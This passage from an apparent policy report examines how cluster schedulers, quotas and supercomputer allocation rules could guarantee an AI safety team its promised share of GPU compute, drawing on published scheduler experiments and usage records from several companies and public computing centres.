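| 1 day | 1,400 | less than 1 | 1,200 |
| 7 days (default) | 10,100 | 4 | 8,200 |
| 14 days | 19,200 | 8 | 15,700 |
| 60 days | 43,300 | 19 | 38,600 |
| No discounting, reset every quarter | 60,000 | 30 | 60,000 |

Labs could plausibly choose any of these. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), a support engineer suggests a half-life of one day to a customer, and calculates that this removes 96.9 per cent of an idle user's past usage in five days. The US national laboratory uses two weeks. Bennett (2020), in *Multifactor priority configuration*, argues that the half-life should depend on the longest job a site allows, so that usage counts for about as long as a job can run. A lab with 60-day runs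 would then fall in the fourth row of the table, and its safety team would get back almost two thirds of what it had lost.

The last row assumes that the run starts on the first day of a 90-day quarter, which leaves 30 days for repayment. If the run starts 30 days before the end of a quarter, the reset erases half the shortfall while the run is still going. If the run ends on the last day of a quarter, the reset erases all of it. Labs often plan large projects by the quarter, so this could happen without management intending it.

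A firmer method is to cap the GPU-days that teams outside safety can use in a quarter. The cluster provides 900,000 GPU-days in 90 days, so the cap would be 720,000. The release run uses 540,000 of those in the first 60 days, which leaves the other teams 180,000 for the last month, or 6,000 GPUs on average. The safety team can use the remaining 4,000 GPUs to catch up. SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* describes a flag that exempts a class of jobs from having their past usage discounted, which the cap would need in order to count the whole quarter's usage.

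This cap has drawbacks. By default, Slurm kills a group's running jobs when the group reaches its limit, so the lab would have to choose the option that starts a job only if the group has enough allowance left to finish it. If the safety team didn't have enough work for 4,000 GPUs in the last month, the unused GPUs would sit idle. SchedMD advises most sites to use a half-life instead of hard limits for this reason. Even with the cap, the team would have had only half its share for the first 60 days, so if its job was to test the new model before release, the remaining compute might arrive too late.

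### Combining the instruments

For this lab, combining several scheduling rules would work better than relying on any one of them. The safety team would have a quota of 2,000 GPUs, with a proportionate share of each chip type, and the right to reclaim them from any borrower. The release run would stay within the other teams' 8,000, and only small, low-priority jobs could borrow. The safety team would then get its chips soon after requesting them, and other teams could use the 800 it wasn't using.

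The release would still take 67.5 days instead of 60. No configuration can remove that delay while the safety team's quota stays at 2,000 and the release run isn't allowed to borrow. Management has to choose between a smaller run and a smaller share for safety before the scheduler can enforce either one.

| Instrument | What it guarantees the safety team | What defeats it | Cost when the team uses only 1,200 of its 2,000 GPUs |
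|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation (Slurm) | 2,000 GPUs at every moment | A second reservation on top of the first, or a release run that starts before the reservation exists | 800 GPUs stand idle |
| Ceiling of 8,000 on all other teams (Slurm) | Room for 2,000 GPUs, but no particular machines | A brief exception, if a long run starts during it | 800 GPUs stand idle |
| Quota with lending but no reclaiming (Kueue's default) | First claim on GPUs as they come free, up to 2,000 | A long job that borrows while the team is quiet | No idle GPUs if others have work, but the team may wait weeks to get its own back |
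| Quota with lending and reclaiming from any borrower (Kueue) | 2,000 GPUs, after a short wait for evictions | An administrator who pauses the team's queue or changes the reclaiming rule | Borrowers lose unsaved work when the team returns |
| Production quota (Borg) | 2,000 GPUs, if the free ones are not too scattered | Selling more production quota than the cluster can support, or moving the team to a lower band | Low-priority jobs fill the gap and lose unsaved work when Borg kills them |
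| Fair share (Slurm) | A better place in the queue after using less than its share | A long run, a higher tier for release jobs, or a short half-life | No idle GPUs if others have work |

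## Experiments on the cost of a guaranteed share

Before a lab's managers agree to a guaranteed share, they will want to know how much it would delay jobs and leave chips idle. Computer scientists have measured these effects on small test clusters and in simulations that replay the job records of real clusters. In a replay, the simulated cluster receives the same jobs at the same times as the real one did, but a different scheduler decides where and when they run.

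### A full quota and a long wait

A quota specifies how many chips a team gets but not where they are. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2020) found in *HiveD* that this can leave a team worse off on a shared cluster than it would be with its own machines.

A safety team and a product team might share two machines with four GPUs each, with a quota of four GPUs per team. The product team starts two jobs that need two GPUs each, and the scheduler puts one on each machine. The safety team then submits a job that needs four GPUs. The four free GPUs are split between the machines, so the safety team has to wait or accept a slower run, even though the product team has stayed within its quota. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, spreading a job over two machines makes it five times slower.

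The slower run would also make the lab appear to have given safety research more compute, because a job that takes five times as long uses five times as many GPU-hours. The researchers would only have waited longer for the same result.

HiveD lets a team reserve groups of neighbouring GPUs, called cells, instead of a number of GPUs. The smallest cell is one GPU. Larger cells are a pair on the same switch, four GPUs on the same processor socket, a machine with eight, and a rack of machines. When a job asks for a cell, HiveD follows three steps:

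1. It looks for a free cell of the right size.
2. If there isn't one, it splits a free cell of the next size up and gives the job one of the pieces.
3. When the job ends, it merges the pieces again if they are all free.

In the example, HiveD splits one machine into two pairs of GPUs to run the product team's first job. The second job gets the other pair, which is now a free cell of the right size. The second machine remains whole, so the safety team's job can start on it immediately.

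Zhao and colleagues proved that a team can always get the cells it has reserved if all the teams' reservations initially fit into the cluster. Low-priority jobs can use idle cells until the team that reserved them wants them back.

Zhao and colleagues tested HiveD on a cluster of 96 GPUs with three existing schedulers. Under ordinary quotas, all three schedulers made some teams wait longer than they would have on private clusters, by up to 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours). HiveD eliminated this extra delay in every case. Jobs took about as long on average as they did when the same schedulers ran the whole cluster without HiveD, which suggests that the guarantee wasted few chips.

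Zhao and colleagues also replayed two months of records from a cluster with 2,232 GPUs and 11 teams. Under heavy load, the extra delay exceeded 8,000 minutes, more than five days, and waits were seven times as long on average. Two large teams, which held 37 per cent of the total quota, would have waited less on private clusters. In a simulation where those two teams left with their machines, the other nine waited much longer. Some of Microsoft's users were in fact going back to private clusters.

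This is fairly strong evidence, because Microsoft had also used HiveD for more than a year to manage over 1,000 GPUs. A lab that adopted HiveD would have to decide how the GPUs in the promised share would be grouped. A team promised 250 separate machines with eight GPUs each would have 2,000 GPUs, but HiveD doesn't guarantee that those machines will be close enough together for one large training run.

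### Measuring delay as a ratio

Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues (2019), in *Themis*, proposed a measure of fairness that takes both waiting and placement into account. They call it finish-time fairness:

ρ = time to finish on the shared cluster ÷ time to finish alone on an equal slice of it.

If four projects share a cluster, an equal slice is a quarter. A ratio of 1 or less means a project loses nothing by sharing, and a ratio of 2 means it takes twice as long.

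Their worked example has four projects on 16 GPUs. One project needs 10,000 GPU-seconds of work, so a private slice of four GPUs would finish it in 2,500 seconds. If the shared cluster gives it only two GPUs, it takes 5,000 seconds, and the ratio of shared to private time is 2. With eight GPUs the ratio is 0.5. With all 16 it is 0.34 instead of 0.25, because the last stage of the project is a single job that can use no more than eight. The ratio also includes time in the queue, so if the project waited 1,000 seconds and then got four GPUs, its ratio would be 1.4.

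The Themis scheduler leases GPUs to projects for a limited time. When leases expire, it offers the free GPUs to the projects with the worst ratios. Each of these projects bids by stating what its ratio would be with various sets of GPUs, and Themis chooses the winners. It holds back part of what each winner would have received, by an amount that depends on how much the winner's presence harms the other bidders. This removes the incentive for projects to lie in their bids. The GPUs it holds back go to projects that were not in the auction.

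Mahajan and colleagues tested Themis with jobs from a large internet company's records, where the median project used 11.5 GPU-days. By their measure, it was at least 2.25 times as fair as the best existing schedulers, and it used the cluster 5 to 250 per cent more efficiently. Fairness and efficiency improved together largely because the older schedulers ignored placement. The two still conflict within Themis, because offering free GPUs only to the worst-off projects protects those projects better but sometimes passes over one that could have made better use of the GPUs.

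Themis is designed to be fair between projects, but a lab promises compute to a team. Each project's equal slice shrinks as more projects join. If 12 more projects joined the 16-GPU cluster, each slice would be one GPU, and the project in the example could take 10,000 seconds and still have a ratio of 1. Other teams could therefore reduce a safety team's share by starting more projects, and the loss would not show up in the ratio. A lab could avoid this by comparing the finish time with what it would be on a fixed slice. If safety has a quota of 2,000 GPUs, a study that would take 24 hours on 2,000 private GPUs but takes 36 on the shared cluster has a ratio of 1.5, however many projects the other teams are running.

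### When some chips are faster

Researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of getting the oldest chips. How much an older chip slows training depends on the model. *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2020) found that one image-recognition model trained nearly ten times as fast on an Nvidia V100 as on an older K80, while a reinforcement learning model trained only twice as fast.

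Their scheduler, Gavel, therefore shares out work done instead of chips. For each job, it calculates the ratio of the job's speed under a proposed division to its speed with equal time on every type of chip. It then chooses the division that makes the lowest ratio as high as possible, after adjusting for any weights the operator has set.

The table shows their example, in which three jobs share one new chip and one old one. This report adds the job names and the last two columns, which are calculated from the example's rounded figures.

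| Job | Speed on new chip | Speed on old chip | Time on new chip | Time on old chip | Work done under Gavel | Work done with a third of each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 45% | 0% | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 45% | 9% | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 9% | 91% | 1.09 | 1.00 |

All three jobs do 8 or 9 per cent more work than they would with a third of each chip. Job C gets this gain while running almost entirely on the old chip, so a safety team with similar jobs might reasonably accept older hardware in exchange for more of it.

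In this example, all three jobs gain by almost the same proportion, even though job A gets 23 per cent of the chip time and job C gets 50 per cent. An outsider who counted GPU-hours would wrongly conclude that the split was unfair to job A. A lab that used Gavel would have to state its promise in terms of work done, which is harder to check than GPU-hours because it depends on each job's speed on each type of chip.

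Teams might also misreport those speeds. Gavel can measure them itself, but Narayanan and colleagues do not claim it is strategy-proof. They cite a proof that no fair-sharing rule can combine strategy-proofness with Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive when one type of chip can substitute for another.

On a small physical cluster, Gavel performed up to 1.4 times better, depending on the goal, than schedulers that ignored differences in speed. In simulations of a larger cluster, it cut the average job completion time by a factor of up to 3.5. Gavel stops and reassigns jobs in rounds, which lasted six minutes in these experiments. The rounds help large jobs, which otherwise wait while small ones take each chip that comes free. But a lab that refuses to preempt its release run could not use rounds on the chips the run occupies.

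### What lending saves

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepShare*, compared fixed quotas directly with quotas that teams can lend. Their scheduler gives each team an assurance score:

assurance = GPUs running the team's guaranteed jobs ÷ the smaller of its quota and its demand.

A safety team with a quota of 2,000 GPUs that needs 1,500 and gets 1,200 scores 0.8. If it needs 5,000 and gets 1,200, it scores 0.6, because need above the quota doesn't count. A team that needs nothing scores 1.

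Each team labels its jobs as guaranteed or best-effort. Guaranteed jobs count against the team's quota, and DeepShare never preempts them. Best-effort jobs can use other teams' idle chips, up to twice the borrower's own quota by default. When chips come free, guaranteed jobs go first, starting with the team that has the lowest assurance. If a guaranteed job still can't start, DeepShare preempts best-effort jobs to make room, preferably ones that have a long time left to run and have rarely been preempted before. It can also run two small jobs on the same GPU if it predicts that neither will slow down much.

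Wang and colleagues replayed 3,200 jobs from a university cluster with 219 GPUs. The table shows some of the results.

| Rule | Average assurance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, first come, first served | 1.00 | 27 hours |
| Fixed quotas, shortest job first | 1.00 | 12 hours |
| Tiresias, which favours jobs that have used little so far | 0.15 | 24 hours |
| What happened on the real cluster | 0.75 | 74 minutes |
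| DeepShare | 1.00 | 19 minutes |

The first row shows that a team can have perfect assurance and still wait more than a day, because jobs beyond its quota must wait even when other teams' chips are idle. But the size of the gap is hard to believe, because the real cluster also used fixed quotas and served jobs in order of arrival, and its average wait was 74 minutes. The cluster's staff may have allowed some informal lending between teams, which would explain its lower assurance, or the simulation may exaggerate how badly fixed quotas perform.

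The test on real hardware is a better guide. Wang and colleagues ran 50 jobs on 16 GPUs, first with fixed quotas and then with lending. Lending cut the average wait by 37 per cent, from 705 seconds to 444, and the time to finish the whole batch from 74 minutes to 56. When they also let pairs of jobs share a GPU, the average wait was 233 seconds with lending and 691 without it. Teams' assurance was at least 95 per cent for 93 per cent of the time. Most lapses happened when several teams submitted jobs at once, or just after DeepShare had stopped a job.

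Another of their experiments comes closest to measuring how much computing capacity the guarantee leaves unused. They kept lending and GPU sharing but made DeepShare ignore assurance. The proportion of time in which teams were properly served fell from about 92 per cent to 66, and the average wait for guaranteed jobs rose from under 900 seconds to about 1,600. The cluster's chips were about as busy as before, or slightly busier. On this workload, then, protecting the quotas left very few extra chips idle once lending was in place.

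Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, reported a similar result from its own clusters. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how the company used Kueue to give teams guaranteed quotas, lend out idle GPUs, and reclaim them by preemption. GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Runway had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed, but its jobs include training runs that last several weeks, whereas the jobs on the university cluster mostly finish within hours.

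Unlike Karma, DeepShare does not repay a team for compute it has missed. It bases its decisions on a score, a moving average that reflects most of a change within about a third of a second. When demand exceeded supply in the simulations, one team's score dropped to 0.72, then returned to 0.95 within a quarter of a second of the surge ending, but the team did not get back the GPU-hours it had lost. A lab that promised 20 per cent of its compute over a year would need a separate record of the shortfall.

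The score also rises when management cuts a quota. If a safety team needs 2,500 GPUs, has a quota of 2,000 and gets 1,000, its assurance is 0.5. If management then lowers the quota to 1,000, the team's assurance rises to 1, though it is still running the same jobs.

### Language-model workloads

Alibaba tested a more cautious form of lending on clusters where much of the work is training and running large language models. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides jobs into a high-priority tier, which the scheduler may not preempt, and a low-priority tier, which runs on the remaining capacity.

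The GFS scheduler forecasts how many GPUs each department's high-priority jobs will need over the next few hours. It deliberately estimates high, for example by choosing a figure that actual demand should exceed only 5 per cent of the time, and lends only the remaining GPUs. If a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and these estimates add up to 9,200, GFS will lend no more than 800, even if 2,000 are idle. It then lends less if it has evicted too many borrowers, and more if evictions are rare but borrowers are waiting a long time.

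Duan and colleagues replayed three months of jobs, about 165,000, on a simulated cluster of 2,296 A100 GPUs. Compared with four other schedulers, GFS cut the average wait for high-priority jobs by 63.5 per cent and the completion time for low-priority ones by 14.5 per cent. In Alibaba's working clusters, evictions of low-priority jobs fell by 33 per cent and their waits by 44 per cent. So a scheduler that can predict when the owner of the chips will need them back can make lending better for both owner and borrower. Such predictions may be difficult for a safety team whose demand jumps when a new model is ready to study, unless the team can tell the scheduler the date in advance.

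Alibaba's way of sorting jobs would be bad for a safety team. Its high-priority tier includes language-model training and serving customers, and Duan and colleagues give "experimental training" as an example of low-priority work. Most safety research consists of experiments, so in a lab that classified jobs this way, safety researchers would be the ones borrowing compute, and their jobs would be the ones the scheduler stops.

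Safety teams also spend much of their compute running finished models, for example to test them for dangerous behaviour. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends idle GPUs between running copies of language models and takes them back within seconds. The borrowed GPUs can process large batches of questions that nobody is waiting on, so a lab could run safety tests overnight on chips that serve customers during the day. This would give the safety team more compute, but the extra compute would not be guaranteed.

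### Larger jobs and reluctant managers

On DeepShare's test cluster, the largest jobs used four of the 16 GPUs, and 92 per cent of jobs used one or two. Wang and colleagues think their results apply best to clusters with tens of GPUs, or a few hundred at most. The release run in the earlier example needs 9,000 of a lab's 10,000 GPUs for 60 days. Even the simulated clusters that Zhao and Duan used, with 2,232 and 2,296 GPUs, were too small for it.

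Chips are easy to lend and take back when jobs are small, because some job is always about to finish and a scheduler that needs eight GPUs can stop one or two borrowers without disturbing the others. This is impossible when a single run fills most of the cluster, so the measured savings are a reasonable guide for a cluster full of experiments but a poor one during a release run. Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute, as Denain and Wu found, but a safety team is most likely to lose its share during those runs.

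None of these experiments includes a manager who wants to break the rule. The researchers chose the quotas or weights, and nobody raised a product team's priority halfway through, as a manager might after a competitor released a model. The researchers were guarding against greedy users. One operator told Mahajan and colleagues that, without firm limits, some individuals "would ignore the rules and dominate the capacity".

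To test the harder case, researchers could replay a cluster's records with two participants. One, with administrative rights, would try to find an extra 1,000 GPUs for a launch. The other, who sees only the usage logs, would try to work out whether the safety team had lost its share. The results would show how much compute an override can take before anybody notices, and which settings make the override easiest to hide. The code for HiveD and GFS is public, and Alibaba has released some of its job records, so a university group could run this experiment without a lab's help.

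## Records from working clusters

In the experiments on lending and reclaiming, researchers chose the quotas and priorities themselves. Records from working clusters show which quotas and priorities managers choose, and what then happens to the teams with the lowest priority. Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have released data from clusters that many teams share, and public supercomputing centers publish their rules for dividing computing time. But no AI company has published records that separate its safety researchers' jobs from everyone else's.

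### Waiting with quota to spare

Philly was a Microsoft service for training machine learning models. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) uses 75 days of Philly's logs from late 2017, which cover 96,260 jobs on thousands of GPUs. The logs include 14 production groups, each of which had a GPU quota from Microsoft. The scheduler lent idle GPUs to groups that wanted more than their quota, and could take them back by preempting jobs once 90 per cent of the cluster was in use.

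A job might have to wait because its group had used up its quota, or because the free GPUs were scattered over too many machines even though the group had quota left. The table shows how often each happened to jobs that needed at least two GPUs.

| GPUs the job needed | Delays because the group had used its quota | Delays because free GPUs were scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 5,168 (41%) | 7,567 (59%) |
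| 5 to 8 | 3,793 (26%) | 10,928 (74%) |
| More than 8 | 66 (2%) | 3,117 (98%) |

About 80 per cent of the total waiting time occurred because free GPUs were scattered across machines. Even when a third of the cluster's GPUs were free, fewer than 4.5 per cent of the machines were completely empty. HiveD is meant to solve this problem by reserving groups of neighbouring chips.

Quotas caused less of the waiting because preemption deals with that kind of delay fairly easily. Little preemption was needed. Jeon and colleagues attribute only 147 job failures to it, across 95 jobs, or about one job in a thousand. Those interruptions were disruptive for the people affected, since half of them hit jobs that had already been running for more than nine hours.

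Once a job had waited long enough, Philly's scheduler stopped looking for neighbouring GPUs and spread the job over more machines. The job started sooner but used its GPUs less efficiently. Jobs with 16 GPUs kept them busy 44 per cent of the time on two machines and 29 per cent on eight.

Most of these delays were short. In one large group, a quarter of the jobs that needed more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes. But in 2017 a job with more than eight GPUs counted as large, and nobody used the Philly cluster to run a language model on thousands of chips.

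### Evaluation jobs behind a reserved run

The closest published parallel to safety work competing with a flagship run comes from Acme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyses records from March to August 2023 for two clusters there with a total of 4,704 A100 GPUs. The laboratory used both clusters only to develop language models.

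Most of the compute went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for these runs so that they would rarely have to wait. Evaluation jobs, which test partly trained models for qualities such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity, had lower priority and ran on the remaining GPUs.

On the newer of the two clusters, called Kalos, pretraining made up 3 per cent of the jobs and used 94 per cent of the GPU-hours. Evaluation made up 93 per cent of the jobs and used 0.8 per cent of the GPU-hours. (A lab that reported its safety work as a share of jobs could make a tiny amount of compute look enormous.)

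Larger jobs usually wait longer because the scheduler has to find more free chips at once. At Acme, however, evaluation jobs had the longest waits of any kind of job, even though they typically needed fewer than four GPUs, compared with more than a hundred for pretraining, and finished soonest once started. The reservation had worked as intended for the team that held it. A lab that reserves chips for its release run and leaves safety tests to share the remainder should expect a similar result, even if no manager decides to delay the tests.

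The laboratory could have shortened the waits by reserving GPUs for evaluation, without slowing pretraining much. Evaluation used 0.8 per cent of GPU-hours, equivalent to about 19 of the 2,416 GPUs on Kalos running all the time, and the laboratory could have reserved several times that number. Some waiting would have remained, because researchers submitted evaluation jobs in large batches, and the last job in a batch has to wait for the others whatever its priority.

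Hu and colleagues made evaluations more efficient. In one coding test, the GPU did useful work only about half the time. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5 per cent of the job, and checking the model's programs, which doesn't require a GPU, took another 19 per cent. Their system separated these steps from the GPU work and finished batches of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

Acme's developers had a strong reason to make that repair. They needed the evaluation results to steer their pretraining runs, so they benefited from the reservation but also suffered from the queue it created. Often no team inside the company needs the results of safety research in this way, and those results may even delay a launch.

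Safety research also needs far more compute than these evaluations did. A fifth of Kalos would have been 483 GPUs, and the pretraining team would certainly have noticed losing them. Nobody had promised evaluation a share either, so Acme's records show the effect of low priority but can't show how a promised quota holds up under pressure.

A safety team may have one advantage that Acme's evaluators lacked. If a company's own rules require certain tests before a release, a long queue for those tests delays the release, so managers will probably move the tests to the front. Managers don't have this reason to prioritize safety work on future models.

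### How one failing job displaces hundreds

Meta's records show more clearly who gets interrupted. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months on two research clusters, one with 16,000 A100 GPUs and one with 8,000. Researchers ran about 4 million jobs on them, using more than 150 million GPU-hours.

Each group of users had a GPU limit that depended on its project's allocation. Slurm, the scheduler, ran jobs in order of priority. It could preempt a job only after the job had run for two hours, a rule Meta adopted so that even the lowest-priority work would make some progress. No job could run for more than seven days.

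On the larger cluster, about 10 per cent of jobs ended in preemption. Large jobs tended to have high priority and small ones the lowest, so a large job could start quickly by displacing small ones. More than 90 per cent of jobs needed less than a full eight-GPU machine, but together they used under a tenth of the GPU time.

A large job could displace smaller ones repeatedly, because whenever one of its machines failed, the whole job stopped and Slurm put it back in the queue with its high priority. For a 1,024-GPU job, the expected time between failures was 7.9 hours. In the worst case that Kokolis and colleagues describe, a 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times and caused 548 preemptions, involving more than 7,000 GPUs in total.

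Kokolis and colleagues assume that jobs save their progress every hour, so an interruption loses half an hour of work on average. On that assumption, the 548 preemptions wasted about 3,500 GPU-hours, which the larger cluster supplies in less than 15 minutes. The researchers who owned those jobs also lost time because they had to queue again. Across the larger cluster, preemptions of this kind accounted for 16 per cent of the compute lost to hardware failures.

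The problem grows with the size of the flagship run. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand machines per day. At that rate, the 9,000-GPU release run in the earlier example would fail about seven times a day for 60 days. If it could preempt safety jobs at every restart, the safety team's work would be interrupted repeatedly even though its quota hadn't changed. A lab could avoid most of these interruptions by keeping a few spare machines for the run, since a restart usually only needs to replace the machine that broke.

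Meta's two-hour rule would suit a safety team that mainly runs short tests, but it would do little for one whose experiments take several days. Meta's quotas also only set maximums, so they didn't reserve GPUs for anyone.

### Low-priority work at Alibaba

Alibaba has published the largest and newest set of records. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in 2025 during which 81 departments shared 155,410 GPUs. Each department has a quota it cannot exceed. Users also choose high or low priority for each job and pay more for high priority, which protects the job from preemption.

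In Alibaba's cluster, users chose high priority for 94 per cent of training jobs and nearly all interactive development, but low priority for 98.6 per cent of offline inference, which includes model evaluation. Choosing low priority was a sensible way to save money, because nobody waits at a screen for the results. But it gave model testing much lower priority than training, as at Acme.

Low-priority tasks risked frequent eviction. Duan and colleagues, whose work led to Alibaba's more cautious form of lending, examined a month of records from October 2024 for a cluster with 10,365 GPUs. The eviction rate for low-priority tasks averaged 49.5 per cent, peaking at 93.5 per cent between ten o'clock and noon and falling to 2.3 per cent at quiet times. In 68 per cent of cases, a task was evicted because a high-priority task had claimed its own reserved quota. A safety team with low priority could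 have run its tests overnight with few interruptions, but at the late-morning peak it would have had nearly all of them evicted.

High-priority jobs rarely waited long. In the 2025 records, nine out of ten high-priority tasks started within 101 seconds. Meiyi Li's *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) estimates from the same records that, among high-priority training and offline jobs, those that had waited an hour or more used less than 0.1 per cent of the power. Only 47 per cent of all runs in the records can be matched to a waiting time, but almost all can be matched in the last 75 days, the period used for this estimate.

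These short waits do not prove that a large job can start immediately. The records include huge numbers of small online services, and on Duan's cluster a year earlier, tasks that needed eight GPUs had a median wait of 4.8 hours. Scattered chips are also still a problem. Li and colleagues calculated that Alibaba had enough idle H20 chips for 32 more jobs of 128 GPUs each, but for only 17 if each job's chips had to be on the same network switch. The idle A100 chips were enough for eight such jobs without the same-switch requirement and none with it.

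Meiyi Li estimates that low-priority work took about a fifth of the power used by all jobs, so work with no guarantee received about the same proportion that OpenAI once promised to safety. Low-priority work's power use was also fairly steady. In 95 per cent of 24-hour periods, the power it actively used never fell below 55 per cent of its average, and some of the low points came early in the six months, when the cluster was smaller.

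When the scheduler evicts one department's job, another department's low-priority job may keep running, so the total barely changes even though one team's work has been interrupted. If a lab put all its safety work in the lowest tier, it could report a respectable share every quarter while individual experiments failed to finish. An outsider would need to see how often the scheduler interrupted safety jobs, as well as how many GPU-hours those jobs used.

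Even GPU-hours may overstate the compute a team used. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) examined 40 million records of jobs that the same cluster's scheduler had assigned to machines. In 52.7 per cent of them, the job never became ready to run, meaning it never finished loading and starting its software. About 92 per cent of training jobs became ready, compared with 42 per cent of offline inference jobs. A lab that counted compute from the moment of assignment would credit teams with chips they had held but never used. The amount could be small, since a failed start may last only a few seconds.

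These records exclude the most important training runs, those for the largest foundation models, which Alibaba trains on separate clusters. A safety team on the shared cluster would therefore never compete with those runs for chips, but its share would be of a smaller total.

### Full clusters that are mostly idle

A cluster can have long queues even when its chips are not busy. *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, a study published in October 2026, recorded ten days on a cluster where jobs waited a median of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. The GPUs were doing computation only 29 per cent of the time.

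On the university cluster that Wang and colleagues used for their simulations, the figure was 20 per cent over one week. Twelve groups there had fixed monthly quotas. During the day, a group would submit a burst of jobs that filled its quota, and its remaining jobs had to wait. Its chips then sat idle overnight. Short jobs had a median wait of 47 minutes, longer than most of them took to run.

This matters for requests like the ones OpenAI's managers turned down. When a manager refuses a team extra compute because every chip is allocated, some of those chips may still be idle. On Kalos, by contrast, the median GPU was 99 per cent busy by the same rough measure, so there was much less idle time to recover. A frontier lab's training clusters are probably more like Kalos than like a university's clusters.

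### Supercomputers with shares set from outside

At each of these companies, the organisation that ran the cluster also decided whose work came first. Those roles are partly separate at large public supercomputers. The US Department of Energy (DOE) pays for Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, and divides their time among several programmes. It does the same at NERSC, a computing centre in California. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, has a share of machines that national centres operate.

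| Machines | Programme | Share of time | Who decides which projects get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier and Aurora | INCITE | Up to 60% | An awards committee, after peer review |
| Frontier and Aurora | ALCC | 10 to 30% | DOE's office for computing research |
| Frontier and Aurora | Director's Discretionary | What remains | The laboratory that runs the machine |
| NERSC | Mission Science | 80% | DOE programme managers |
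| NERSC | ALCC | 10% | DOE's office for computing research |
| NERSC | Director's Reserve | 10% | NERSC |
| EuroHPC machines | The Union's share | 35 to 50% | The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking |

INCITE is for very large scientific projects. In its call for proposals for 2027, INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. A node is one machine within the supercomputer and usually contains several GPUs. Competition is strong, and for 2026, OLCF (2026), the facility that runs Frontier, reported 143 proposals for a total of more than 141 million node-hours across three machines. The facilities check whether each project is technically ready, and a committee combines their findings with the peer reviews.

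INCITE also commits 10 per cent of allocatable time to researchers within ten years of their doctorate. This is the closest these programmes come to a quota for safety research, because it protects a group that might do badly in open competition. Fourteen projects from this group won awards for 2026.

The larger shares are loosely worded, and a lab that copied the wording for a safety pledge would be promising rather little. "Up to 60 per cent" is a ceiling, so INCITE could receive 45 per cent without anyone breaking a rule. ALCC, a programme for DOE's own research priorities, does have a minimum. It gets "10% to 30%" of each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Both shares are percentages of allocatable time, which may be less than all the hours that a machine could run.

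ALCC partly makes up for this by publishing amounts of compute. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimates that the programme will have 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora in 2026–27. Anyone can compare those estimates with what projects later receive, a check that OpenAI's 2023 promise did not allow.

### Charging for time, and taking it back

NERSC gives each project a balance of hours and deducts what the project uses, "like a withdrawal from a bank account", according to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. Once the balance reaches zero, the project can't charge any more work to it. This limits how much a project can use, but a positive balance doesn't guarantee that machines will be free on a given day.

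ALCC takes back time from projects that use it too slowly. On 1 March 2027, DOE will check how much of its allocation each project has used. A project that has used less than 25 per cent will lose half of its unused balance, and one that has used between 25 and 50 per cent will lose a quarter. For example, a project that had used 200,000 of its million node-hours would lose 400,000. According to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, the lead researchers get a reminder two weeks before the reduction and can ask for an exemption up to a week before it.

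The rule stops projects from holding time that others could use, but it would penalize a safety team that works in bursts. The team in the earlier example has a fifth of 1,000 chips, or 2,400 chip-months a year, and needs 50 chips for nine months and 650 for the next three. After nine months it has used 450 chip-months, just under 19 per cent of its allocation, so under ALCC's rule it would lose half of the remaining 1,950. It would then have 975 chip-months for work that needs 1,950. The team would have to get an exemption, and in a private lab it would be asking the same managers who wanted the chips for something else.

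NERSC distributes most of its computing time before the year begins and can award any remaining time during the year. Projects reapply every year. Each DOE science programme has its own pool of hours, and according to NERSC's instructions for 2026 applicants, anyone who requests more than a tenth of a pool sees a warning on the form. One project is therefore unlikely to use up a whole programme's share unnoticed.

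### Did the promised shares arrive?

NERSC's announced division of computer time has hardly changed in more than a decade. A NERSC page archived in 2013 lists the same 80, 10 and 10 per cent shares as the current page, although some of the programmes have changed their names. The denominator may have changed slightly, since the older page gives percentages of the "DOE Allocation" and the current one gives percentages of "All Computer Time". The pages don't show whether the machines delivered those shares every year.

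ALCF, the Argonne facility that runs Aurora, lists 29 million node-hours for INCITE and 14 million for ALCC in its annual report for 2025. The ratio is about two to one, as a division of 60 and 30 per cent would produce. This is only weak evidence that the programmes received their full shares, because the ratio would be the same if both had received half of what they were due. Confirming it would require knowing the machine's total node-hours and whether the 29 million were awarded or actually used.

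EuroHPC involves more parties. The Joint Undertaking acquired the machines, and national supercomputing centres house and operate them. PRACE's *Access to EuroHPC systems*, an older page by an association of European computing centres, gives the EU's share as 35 to 50 per cent of total capacity. An EU regulation governs who may use that share, and EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists researchers from universities, public authorities and industry among those eligible.

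A contract also binds the operator. EuroHPC JU (2022) drafted a hosting agreement for its mid-range machines with sections on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and the end of a machine's operation. A centre that gave some of the Union's time to its own country's researchers would be breaking its agreement with the machine's owner. Only each centre's usage records can show whether the Union's users have received their 35 to 50 per cent.

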